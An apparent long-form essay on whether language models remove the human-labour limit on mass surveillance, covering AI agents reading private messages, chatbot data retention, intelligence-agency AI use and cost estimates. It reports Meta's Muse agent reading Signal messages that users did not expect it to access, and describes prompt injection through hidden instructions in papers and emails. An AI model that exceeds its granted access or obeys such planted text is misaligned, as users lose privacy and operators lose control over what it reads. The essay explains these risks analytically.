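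Shivam, in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's AI agent, Muse. A Meta employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, and that she had never given it access to other apps. Reuters tested Muse with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android, Muse read the text of Signal messages from notifications. On a Mac, it navigated to Signal, took screenshots and extracted the text. The testers couldn't reproduce this on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse uses only permissions that users explicitly grant, and that some of the incidents employees reported were hallucinations, or things the AI had made up.

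Both sides may be right about the permissions, since users granted them during setup but probably didn't expect Muse to read messages in another company's encrypted app. An Apple update blocked this method on Macs that week, but according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026), it also introduced new permissions that allow agents to do similar things with more warnings.

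### What the platform companies say

In a Politico report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Udbhav Tiwari, who leads strategy at Signal, warned that governments could demand the data that AI agents collect instead of breaking encryption or putting spyware on phones. He said that billions of devices constantly spying on their users would make the Snowden revelations look like a joke. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Politico and, according to The Korea Times, didn't immediately respond to questions about Signal's post.

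Siri AI does some of its work on the device and sends the rest to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers don't store the data or show it to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. In October Apple added an optional setting that keeps Siri out of chosen apps. The list of excluded apps starts out empty, according to Engadget's *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*.

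In 2025, Google let Gemini work with apps such as WhatsApp even for people who had turned off their activity history. bin.ua's *Google дає Gemini доступ до сторонніх додатків на Android без згоди користувачів*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, quotes Google as saying the change was good for users because they could still send messages or start calls. Google also said nobody reviews these users' Gemini chats.

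Tiwari's comparison with Snowden is about what could happen. The NSA programmes were already collecting data when Snowden exposed them, whereas 24 Chasa reports no case of a government demanding messages that an assistant had read. If Apple's description of its servers is accurate, a government that asked for last month's messages would get nothing from those servers. Apple also limited where Siri AI was available at launch, keeping it off iPhones in the EU and not offering it in China.

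But a government could also ask a company to change its system, as the US government did with Apple in 2016. Help Net Security reports that Signal doesn't consider private servers a full answer, because the platform companies still decide what guarantees to offer. Signal is right that this makes its users depend on Apple's future decisions as well as its current ones. Assistants whose servers store the text they receive are a more immediate concern, because a government could demand that text without asking the company to change its system.

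### What chatbot companies hold

People also tell chatbots a great deal directly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so all chatbots together very likely have more than a billion by now. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI took part in, reported that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If each message and its reply came to 500 words, that would be nearly 8 terabytes of text a day. This is slightly more than the 7.3 terabytes a day that the NSA selected for review in 2013, which probably weren't all text.

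Most of this material would be of little interest to an intelligence officer. The study found that about 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, and that people often wanted practical advice or help with writing. It classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, but 1.9% of 18 billion is about 340 million messages a week. Other messages can be revealing too. For example, someone who asks how to word a resignation letter shows the AI company that they may be planning to quit, before their employer knows.

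Companies keep even the chats that users don't want saved. In November 2026, Google announced in *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* that it would keep future chats for around two months when users turn their history off, partly for safety reasons. The old limit was 72 hours (Сизов, 2026, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*). OpenAI may keep temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats with its Claude models for 30 days by default. By comparison, XKEYSCORE typically held content for three to five days in 2009.

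The companies may keep some chats beyond these periods for legal or security reasons. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times was suing it over copyright. The order applied for several months and overrode the deletion settings of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Governments have so far requested little data from AI assistants, according to the figures that companies publish. OpenAI reported fewer than 200 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025, and only a few dozen were for the content of chats. Its total has probably grown since then. Google, which also holds email and search records, receives well over 100,000 government requests in a typical half-year. US law lets companies report national-security demands only in broad ranges, so the published counts are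 a poor guide to how much intelligence agencies request.

A company can analyse its users without a government request. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an early method for doing this. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries. A model then labels each group, leaving out private details, so that staff see topics such as "debugging web apps" instead of individual chats. The system drops groups that are too small, because a topic that only three people discuss might identify them.

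Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations. It also used the method to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. To remove them, somebody had to trace the group back to its accounts. Clio's privacy protections are real, but they depend on how Anthropic chooses to run the system, and a company with different aims could use the same method to look for groups of union organisers. The method has since become routine. Anthropic has used it for regular reports on how people use AI at work, and *How People Use ChatGPT* also relied on models to classify messages without researchers reading them.

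### Comparing companies with agencies

The claim that AI companies are already comparable to intelligence agencies is most plausible for Google. It runs Gmail, a search engine and the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, and has a leading AI model that can read the data they produce. If Google's staff were free to look, they could probably learn more about a regular Gmail user than an NSA analyst could from a week of XKEYSCORE data. But Google had most of that data before it had Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI also have excellent models, but they have far fewer sources of data.

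| | Chatbot company | Phone platform company | Signals intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data it gets | Users, and people they write about | Users, and people they exchange messages with | Targets, their contacts, and whole populations in some places |
| What it can read | Chats, uploaded files and connected accounts | Data on its own services, and whatever its assistant sends to servers that keep it | Whatever it can intercept, buy, demand or decrypt |
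| How to avoid it | Don't use the chatbot, and hope your friends don't mention you | Use another phone, and hope your friends do too | Very difficult for a target |
| Can it force others to hand over data? | No | No | Often, through its government's legal powers |

A smuggler who thinks OpenAI is watching him can stop using ChatGPT, but he can't easily run a smuggling business without phones. Agencies choose their sources to reach people like him, while companies mostly hold data on people who have no reason to hide. Company data, like the data that brokers sell, is therefore better suited to monitoring the general population than to catching spies.

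Phone platform companies have unusual power because they can change what billions of devices do by sending out an update. In Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, which also relays reporting from Politico, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi warns that companies controlling operating systems could end up deciding how much privacy people get, even when those people deliberately choose private services. That is closer to an intelligence agency's power than anything a chatbot company has. However, researchers can test what a phone does, as they did with Muse, so a company that secretly copied everyone's messages would seriously risk getting caught. Outsiders have a much harder time checking what happens to data on a company's servers.

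Agencies can also get data from companies, which can't get data from agencies in return. PRISM is one example, and police can get warrants for chatbot logs. Some AI companies refuse to let customers use their models for surveillance, but that doesn't exempt the companies from valid legal orders for stored data. Under either kind of demand, a company can't hand over chats it has already deleted. Google now keeps unsaved Gemini chats for two months instead of three days, so a government can request about twenty times as many days of them.

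## How collected material is selected and read

Agencies delete most stored messages before anyone looks at them. To illustrate where messages are discarded, suppose the NSA records a six-minute call to a shipping clerk in Karachi from his cousin in Dubai. They speak Balochi, a language with several million speakers but not much text online. The cousin asks him to keep "the sofa", meaning a container of rifle parts, off Thursday's list.

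### From the recording to the report

First, software has to turn the captured signal into something a person can use. For a phone call, it identifies the data as a call, separates it from other traffic on the line, and attaches the two numbers and the time. This step isn't always automatic. An internal document in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes NSA analysts who used special tools on data from hacked computers, partly because some of it was "not designed to be human accessible".

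A filter then compares the call with a list of selectors. If either man's number is on the list, the NSA can keep the call for years. If not, the NSA keeps it only in places where it stores everything, and deletes it after days or weeks. This is the largest loss of data that outsiders can quantify. By the NSA's 2013 figures, it selected one part in 4,000 of the data it touched. Much of the rest was presumably films and software updates, so a phone call had a better chance of being selected.

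Next, an analyst has to search for the call, which is easy if they already suspect the clerk and have his number. Searching by keyword requires text, and documents that Snowden leaked show that the NSA was turning speech into rough, searchable transcripts by the mid-2000s. But a search for "rifle" won't find a call about a sofa. Analysts can also search for odd patterns, and an NSA presentation on XKEYSCORE gave the example of a target who speaks German but is in Pakistan. That kind of search wouldn't pick out a man speaking Balochi in Karachi, which isn't unusual.

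If the call does turn up, a linguist listens to it. Transcribing speech by hand often takes about four hours per hour of recording, so this call would take nearly half an hour, plus time for translation. The linguist may never have heard of the cousin and has to decide whether "sofa" is a code word.

Finally, an analyst writes a report, which might give a policy maker two sentences about the clerk. According to Just Security, US intelligence directives require analysts to document where each claim came from, how credible the source is, and which parts are inferences. Readers should be able to find and check the sources.

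### How much a workforce can read

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is the usual example of surveillance that relied on human labour. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by a common estimate, 189,000 informants, in a country of 16 million people. That is one staff member for every 176 residents, or one for every 57 if informants are included. At the same ratio of staff to residents, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time staff. Even the Stasi couldn't listen to everyone, and many of its staff did other work, including about 11,000 soldiers in a guards regiment.

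The NSA is much smaller. CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026) mentions a hub with over 20,000 employees, apparently the headquarters in Maryland. If 20,000 people did nothing but read for seven hours a day at 240 words a minute, each would read about 100,000 words a day, and together they would read about 2 billion. This estimate is generous because it leaves no time for translating or taking notes, and many NSA employees are engineers or mathematicians.

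The table applies the same reading speed to some of the volumes from earlier sections, assuming 100-word messages, two-minute calls and no days off.

| Material | Amount per day | Full-time readers or listeners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702, if each target accounts for 5 messages a day | 170 million words | 1,700 |
| Section 702, if each target accounts for 50 messages a day | 1.7 billion words | 17,000 |
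| Palestinian calls, at Unit 8200's goal of a million an hour | 800,000 hours of audio | 114,000 |
| Everything the NSA selected in 2013, if it was all plain text | 1.2 trillion words | 12 million |

At the lowest rate, the NSA could have people read every Section 702 message. But listening to every Palestinian call would take more people than the Stasi employed, even though the population is a third the size of East Germany's. So Schneier's claim about human labour holds up well for bulk collection, such as the Palestinian calls, but much less well for targeted collection, such as Section 702.

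### What language models change

Language models let analysts search by meaning. One common method uses a model to convert each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the analyst's question in the same way and returns the messages whose lists are closest to it. Just Security gives the example of asking who is organising a protest. The search can find someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone typing that person's name. Similarly, asking who is hiding cargo from inspectors might find the call about the sofa.

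A model can also summarise thousands of documents together. An analyst with 3,000 messages from a smuggling ring could ask it who gives the orders and what changed in June, instead of having a person spend three days reading them. Models are better than older software at interpreting slang and hints because they use knowledge from their training. For example, a model could point out that a sofa is a strange thing to find on a list of machine parts.

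Rough machine translation lets the few linguists who know Balochi spend their time on calls that look promising. However, models tend to be weaker in languages with little text online, which are often the languages where an agency is shortest of linguists.

The biggest change may be that an analyst could have a question checked against every new call. Agencies have long had software that alerts them when a selector appears. With a language model, an analyst could write "tell me when anyone at this port talks about leaving something off a list" without knowing who will say it or what words they will use. The agency could also use the model to search everybody's old recordings for something new, whereas SOMALGET let analysts go back through one phone number's calls.

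### What agencies are known to use

American officials have been fairly open about wanting AI to help sort what their agencies collect. In September 2026 David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that "volume has always been a problem", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more", and he expected AI to greatly speed up some tasks that now take analysts days or weeks. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has the same problem with images. Its deputy head, William Adkins, said "we don't have enough humans to go through all this" in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

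Imbordino was mostly describing plans. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting from May, provides better evidence of current use. It reports that AI has helped spy agencies sift through massive amounts of intelligence and is particularly valuable for finding intercepts that people had overlooked. It gives no examples or figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

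In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he didn't say which ones it uses, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The NSA is experimenting with Mythos, a model from Anthropic. The known experiments involve hacking, such as testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones. They don't show that the NSA is using Mythos to read intercepted messages.

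In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was building a model similar to ChatGPT, trained on huge numbers of intercepted Arabic calls and texts. Existing models were much better at formal written Arabic than at the dialects people speak on the phone. Intelligence officers would be able to ask the new model questions about the people they were monitoring. The reporters couldn't establish whether the unit had started using it.

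In 2020, before ChatGPT, a study GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, recommended that Britain's intelligence agencies use AI to analyse video and audio, among other things (City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*). Privacy International's *The Use and Regulation of AI in UK Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate, profile people and judge the sentiment of what they write. This is a reasonable guess, based partly on what other countries do and what AI tools can do.

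The most reliable account comes from New Zealand, because its author had access to classified material. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026) reviewed the country's two intelligence agencies as their official inspector. He found that they used AI for jobs such as triaging large, messy datasets before people analysed them. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. New Zealand's agencies are small and he found them cautious, so his findings are weak evidence about agencies in Israel or the United States.

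### Where machine reading goes wrong

Language models sometimes invent things and state them as confidently as everything else. Speech recognition systems can do this too. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper system on thousands of recordings and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Over a third of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. The problem was worse in recordings with long pauses, which are common in phone calls. Newer systems are probably better, but a system that transcribed a million calls an hour and invented something in one call in 10,000 would still produce 2,400 false transcripts a day.

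Models can also give different answers to the same question. An agency can reduce this variation by turning off the randomness in a model's settings, and it can save every answer. But rewording the question may still change the answer, so an analyst who expects to find a smuggler could, perhaps without realizing it, keep rephrasing the question until the model labels someone a smuggler.

Just Security argues that it is hard to see how a language model could meet the sourcing rules for intelligence reports, because its statements come from patterns across its training data and not from particular sources. This is a serious problem when a model answers from memory, but an agency can instead have the model answer from retrieved messages and cite them. Just Security mentions this method but considers it unproven for intelligence work. Ordinary software could check that a cited message exists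 and contains the quoted words, which would address much of the objection. Someone would still have to judge the model's inferences, such as whether the cousin who said "sofa" meant rifle parts.

Studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, suggest that analysts would trust an AI's answer too much if it was confident and well argued. A linguist who receives the clerk's call labeled "probable arms smuggling" will listen to it differently from one who receives it without a label.

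Someone who expects a machine to read their messages can also try to mislead it. A model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, some written in white text on a white background. A smuggler could hide a similar line in an email, telling the model to summarise it as a note about furniture. This could easily backfire, because few innocent people hide instructions to an AI in their emails, and an agency can search for them.

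Fake conversations would be harder to detect. A government could use a language model to write thousands of plausible chats about an attack it isn't planning, and send them over a line it knows the NSA taps. Governments have long fed false information to eavesdroppers, but writing it used to take a lot of labour.

### Can people check the output?

The agencies' answer to these problems is that people will check. Kosiba told his audience in August that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" it. He was talking about legal compliance, not the accuracy of summaries, but for the sake of argument we can assume the promise covers both.

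If a model read 17 million messages a day and flagged one in a hundred, people would have 170,000 to check. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,000 full-time staff, or 6,000 if three people checked each message. The NSA could probably provide 2,000 staff but would struggle to provide 6,000. If the model flagged only one message in 10,000, twenty people could check each flagged message once. An agency can therefore reduce the staff it needs by having the model flag fewer messages, but the model will then probably miss more relevant ones.

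Nobody would check the messages the model discarded, and reading random samples of them wouldn't help much. If one discarded message in a million was important, a team that read 1,000 a day would expect to find one about every three years. It would be better to add test messages that the agency already knows are important and count how many the model catches. If any agency does this, it hasn't published the results.

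Summaries are also hard to check for omissions. An analyst can check a summary against the messages it cites within minutes, but finding what it left out means reading all 3,000 messages, which takes the three days the summary was supposed to save. So the promise that humans check the model's work is believable for the claims in a finished report, but not for everything the model read to produce it.

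Most bulk data would otherwise go unread. An agency looking for smugglers is therefore better off with an AI reader that misses half of them than with no reader, as long as its staff can keep up with the false alarms. Innocent people are less safe, because the AI may flag a harmless conversation, such as one about buying a sofa, that nobody would otherwise have heard.

### Chips and old networks

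Intelligence agencies can't add computing power as quickly as AI companies, because their classified networks never connect to the public internet and need separate data centres with stricter security. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a shortage of chips had kept the CIA, the NSA and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on those networks. These versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the agencies hadn't budgeted enough in earlier years for facilities that could run them.

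The White House approved a secret $9 billion request to fix this, but Congress still had to approve it. The White House also moved another $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait for the data centres. In the meantime, the White House let the NSA keep using Mythos, which can run on older chips, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat. Parts of the NSA later temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government over export controls.

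The shortage matters less for simple work, because older chips can run models good enough to filter out spam or roughly translate a call in a major language. It is most limiting for difficult questions that draw on thousands of documents, where the newest models have the biggest advantage.

Agencies could also do some of the work on unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other agencies discovered a breach in a system for open-source intelligence, according to The New York Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Officials said no classified material was at risk, but the questions analysts type into such a system could reveal what they are looking for, even if every document in it is public.

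Old networks are another obstacle. On 17 November 2026 the NSA acknowledged a "temporary degradation" of its classified internal network during scheduled maintenance (Reuters' *Classified US national security communications network hit by outage*). CNN reported that the disruption kept much of the workforce at home for three days. Officials linked it to updates for PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, issued after AI tools helped researchers find security flaws in it. The NSA's centre in Georgia couldn't use the network to reach colleagues in the Middle East during a war with Iran, although it had back-ups.

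The most important collection systems kept working during the NSA network outage. A former senior NSA official told CNN that the outage could affect "analysis and reporting" but that staff would find ways to handle the highest priorities (Attack of the Fanboy, *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*). For four days in January 2000, a similar network failure largely stopped the agency from processing the data it had collected (NSA, *Q5 Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage*, 2000). Regional centres took over the essential work.

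In 2026 the network was running again by the second day, but the NSA still limited how many staff came in because it feared that too many people logging on at once would cause more trouble. CBS reported this, according to ynet's *בזמן מלחמה עם איראן*. A network in that state would probably also struggle if thousands of AI agents were running searches on it.

Another former official told CNN that the network "wasn't designed, it evolved." One source said that many of the NSA's other networks escaped the outage because they are so old and closed off from each other. The same separation limits what a model can read. The recording of the clerk's call might be on one network while a report naming his cousin as an arms dealer is on another. A model with access to both could connect them in seconds, but a model with access only to the recording might treat it as an ordinary conversation about a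 sofa.

The NSA could connect more of its networks, but it keeps many of them separate so that a single spy or leaker can't get everything. A model that could search all of them would be extremely useful to the agency's analysts, but it would be equally useful to a future leaker like Edward Snowden.

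## What it would cost for AI to read everything

On generous assumptions, a full-time human reader gets through 100,000 words a day. A cheap language model can read the same amount for about a cent. The cost of having a model read any set of material comes from a simple formula:

cost per day = items per day × tokens per item × price per token

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge for tokens, found that input prices (for reading text, not writing it) ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. The median was under $0.50 by early 2026. Most of the useful range lies between $0.10, the price of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, and $4, which buys a much more capable model.

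If the NSA collects 17 million 100-word messages a day under Section 702, it would need 17,000 people to read them. The cheap model could read them for about $230 a day and the expensive one for about $9,000. The NSA could easily afford either, so cost doesn't limit the use of AI to read messages collected through targeted surveillance. Reading what whole populations say and do would cost much more.

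### Every camera in the United States

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, applied the formula to security cameras in March 2026, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed that a model would look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds:

- 100 million cameras × 8,640 frames a day = 864 billion frames a day
- 864 billion frames × 1,000 tokens = 864 trillion tokens a day
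- 864 trillion tokens × $0.10 per million = $86.4 million a day, or $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He gives no source for his figure of 100 million cameras, and the best-known count is lower. CBS News reported an IHS Markit estimate that the United States had 70 million in 2018, many owned by businesses. Employees of OpenAI and Google used the same number in a 2026 court brief, quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum post *I want the deal that the US government got*. With 70 million cameras, the cost falls to $22 billion. But IHS Markit expected 85 million by 2021, so 100 million is a reasonable guess for 2026.

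The frame rate matters more. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 130 metres between frames taken ten seconds apart, so it could pass a camera without appearing in any of them. One frame a second would catch it, but would cost $315 billion a year.

Patel's estimate also covers only what the model reads. Writing a 100-token note about each frame would add $12.6 billion at Gemini 2.0 Flash's output price of $0.40 per million tokens. But most cameras point at an unchanging car park or corridor for most of the day, and simple software can detect and discard frames in which nothing has moved. Discarding nine frames in ten would reduce the original $31.5 billion to about $3 billion.

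### Everything anyone says

People speak roughly 15,000 words a day. Mehl and colleagues, who fitted several hundred American and Mexican students with recorders for a 2007 paper, found an average of about 16,000. If someone recorded and transcribed all human speech, the sums would be:

- 15,000 words × 8.2 billion people × 1.3 tokens a word = 160 trillion tokens a day
- at $0.10 per million = $16 million a day, or $5.8 billion a year
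- at $4 per million = $640 million a day, or $234 billion a year

This is a little too high, since babies don't talk and students may talk more than most people.

Transcribing the world's speech would cost far more than having a cheap model read the text. At 150 words a minute, each person talks for 100 minutes a day, or nearly 14 billion hours a day worldwide. When OpenAI began selling transcription with its Whisper model in 2023, it charged $0.006 a minute. At that price, transcribing everything would cost $1.8 trillion a year. Even at 4 cents an hour, close to the cheapest commercial rate, it would cost $200 billion a year.

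An agency could avoid most of this cost by having people's phones do the work. Phones can already transcribe speech without a server, and their owners pay for the chip and the electricity. Each phone would then send less than 100 kilobytes of text a day. Only a company that controls the operating system, or a government that could compel such a company, could arrange this for billions of people.

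### Private messages

Text messages are much cheaper to read because people write so much less than they say. In October 2020, Mark Zuckerberg said that WhatsApp was delivering about 100 billion messages a day. If a message averages 15 words, or about 20 tokens:

- 100 billion messages × 20 tokens = 2 trillion tokens a day
- at $0.10 per million = $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year
- at $4 per million = $8 million a day, or $2.9 billion a year

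WhatsApp has grown since then, and the count leaves out iMessage, WeChat, Telegram and ordinary texts. But reading even five times as many messages with the cheap model would cost only $365 million a year. End-to-end encryption is a far bigger obstacle than the cost.

These figures assume that the system sends messages to the model in batches. The model needs instructions with each request, and sending 200 tokens of instructions with every 20-token message would cost eleven times as much. Sending a day's conversation at once avoids most of this extra cost and gives the model context for messages like "yes, Thursday".

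Human reviewers would probably cost more than the model. If the model flagged one message in a million, they would have 100,000 a day to check. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,200 reviewers. If each cost $150,000 a year including overheads, the total would be about $180 million, more than twice the cost of having the cheap model read all 100 billion messages.

### Budgets and existing AI use

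The best yardstick for the token counts comes from *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's costs and computing power. It cites an estimate that all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, or 432 trillion a day. Google, which puts AI summaries in its search results, accounted for nearly a quarter of that.

| Material | Tokens a day | Yearly cost at $0.10 | Yearly cost at $4 | Compared with all providers' tokens |
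|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million US cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 864 trillion | $31.5 billion | $1.3 trillion | 200% |
| All human speech, once transcribed | 160 trillion | $5.8 billion | $234 billion | 37% |
| WhatsApp messages at the 2020 rate | 2 trillion | $73 million | $2.9 billion | 0.5% |
| Everything the NSA selected in 2013, if it was all plain text | 1.6 trillion | $58 million | $2.3 billion | 0.4% |

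The total number of tokens used across all providers is uncertain. Goldman Sachs forecasts that monthly use will multiply 24 times to 120 quadrillion, which implies a starting point of 5 quadrillion. The estimate that Epoch AI cites comes to about 13 quadrillion a month. The two figures may describe different dates or count different things. Even on the higher figure, watching America's cameras would take twice as many tokens as all the world's AI services use.

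The US government spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year. At $0.10 per million tokens, the camera scheme would cost 30% of that and reading the world's speech 5.5%. The $9 billion that the White House requested to address the agencies' chip shortage would cover the cost of reading all human speech for a year and a half at the same price, not counting transcription. Private companies already spend on this scale too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026.

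Schneier identified human labour as the limit on mass spying, but it would therefore be much less of a limit if a cheap model were good enough. With a $4 model, the US intelligence budget would cover only the text cases.

### Reading in two stages

In practice, an operator would use a cheaper model to select what goes to the $4 model. A first pass over the world's speech with a $0.10 model would cost $5.8 billion a year. Passing on 1% to the $4 model would add $2.3 billion, for a total of about $8 billion, compared with $234 billion for using the $4 model on everything.

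At these prices, the two stages cost the same when the cheap model passes on 2.5% of what it reads. Below that share, the first stage costs more than the second, and lowering its price saves more than having the model pass on less. A first-stage model priced at $0.01 per million tokens would cut the total to about $3 billion if it still passed on only 1%.

Besides rereading, the expensive stage could search other records and write up a case, as an analyst would. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human for tasks at the limit of what they can do. On that basis, an investigation that takes a $600-a-day analyst one day would cost about $18 with a model. A million such investigations a day would cost $6.6 billion a year. However, "the limit" means tasks that the models complete only half the time, so many of the investigations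 would be useless or wrong.

The weak point of a two-stage system is that the expensive model can't recover calls the cheap one discarded. If the first stage misses 30% of smugglers' calls, the whole system misses at least 30%, however accurate the second stage is. The missed calls are likely to be the carefully worded ones, like the shipping clerk's call about a sofa.

### Costs outside the formula

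The formula covers only the cost of running the model. Storing the audio of all human speech at phone quality would take about 80 petabytes a day. At a typical cloud price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a year of audio would cost about $7 billion a year. That is more than it would cost to read it with the $0.10 model, although archival storage is cheaper.

Connecting cameras would be harder than storing their footage. If 100 million cameras each sent a 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds, they would send 86 petabytes a day, three times what the NSA said it touched daily in 2013. The internet could handle that. But many security cameras record to a device on site, and someone would have to connect them. Connecting all 100 million at $100 each would cost $10 billion, and many owners might refuse.

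In their court brief, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, the AI company employees concede that today's data streams sit in separate, inconsistent systems and take a lot of human effort to join. They think AI could remove those barriers. It could plausibly handle the technical part, such as converting one company's records into another's format, but a model can't make a shopkeeper hand over a password. Firms that sell cloud-connected cameras have less of this problem because their customers have already connected the cameras.

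List prices also differ from the actual cost of computing. Epoch AI estimated that the world's most advanced Nvidia systems, about 48,000 racks of chips, could read 160 billion tokens a second while writing 20 billion, if they all ran a leading open model and requests were fairly short. The camera scheme needs to read 10 billion a second, about 6% of that reading capacity, so roughly 3,000 racks would be enough.

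At about 130 kilowatts each, those racks would need a little under half a gigawatt with cooling. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building cost spread over five years, half that capacity would cost a little over $4 billion a year, about a seventh of Patel's figure. This is a rough lower estimate, because it assumes that the racks are busy around the clock and that frames are no harder to process than text. Still, a government that built its own data centre could probably pay much less than list price.

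Getting the chips could be difficult. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run models was growing 3.4 times a year while demand was growing about tenfold, and in November it said demand still exceeded supply. A government could outbid other buyers or take priority by law, but it would compete with companies that also have tens of billions of dollars to spend.

China has many more cameras and fewer good chips. Running Patel's scheme on 500 million cameras would take 50 billion tokens a second, ten times what all the world's providers were processing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States. Chinese police would have to be very selective about which cameras they monitored with a large model.

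### How fast the price is falling

Patel expects the cost to fall tenfold every year, so that by 2030 watching every corner of the country might cost less than remodelling the White House. Some evidence supports a fall that fast. Epoch AI found that, on six tests of AI ability, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. It doubted that the fastest falls would continue. Its newer estimate, from September 2026, is a factor of 13 a year.

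In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) found that the price of having AI models complete tests of science, maths and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete a test, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The rate depended heavily on the models' ability. On the science test, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7 for the lowest.

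The slowest estimated price decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford paper that uses a price index for the whole market, similar to the ones statisticians use for computers. For models of constant ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a range of 10% to 59%. It didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu couldn't establish a decline in the price per completed task, but had too little data to rule out the one Epoch AI found.

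These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas the Oxford index averages over all models on sale. A surveillance agency would want the cheapest model that is good enough, which seems closer to what Epoch AI measures. But Zhu also checked something similar and found that the lowest price per token fell 37% a year among models of at least middling ability by the standards of January 2025, and 57% a year among those that would have ranked in the top quarter then.

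Price per token is probably the better guide for bulk reading. A new model can make a maths problem cheaper by reasoning in fewer tokens, but a phone call has as many words as it had last year. Describing a camera frame or sorting dinner plans from arms deals is also closer to the easy work that fell 1.7 times a year than to PhD-level science. Here is what each rate would do to Patel's $31.5 billion:

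| Yearly fall in price | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (Patel) | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| Fivefold (the low end of MIT's main range) | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 1.7-fold (MIT's lowest-scoring group, and close to the Oxford index) | $18.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

The bottom row seems the safest forecast for simple reading, although prices can fall suddenly. Zhu found that half of the decline came in two months, when companies released cheap new models such as GPT-5 nano. Even at the slow rate, the camera scheme would cost less than 4% of the 2024 intelligence budget by 2030.

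Long-run cost forecasts depend heavily on how fast prices fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that better software and model design cut the price of running open models by a factor of 3.2 a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 6.8, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. After four years, the camera bill would be about $5.6 billion at the slowest rate in that range and about $15 million at the fastest.

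Costs would rise for an agency that always used the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on their tests was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. So an agency could spend its savings from cheap triage on better investigations, and its total spending would stay the same.

### Reading once and keeping up

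All of these estimates cover the cost of a model reading each item once. That is enough to tell whether a call is about smuggling, but not whether a man's behaviour has changed since March. A model has no access to earlier calls unless the system includes them in its input again, which uses more tokens each time.

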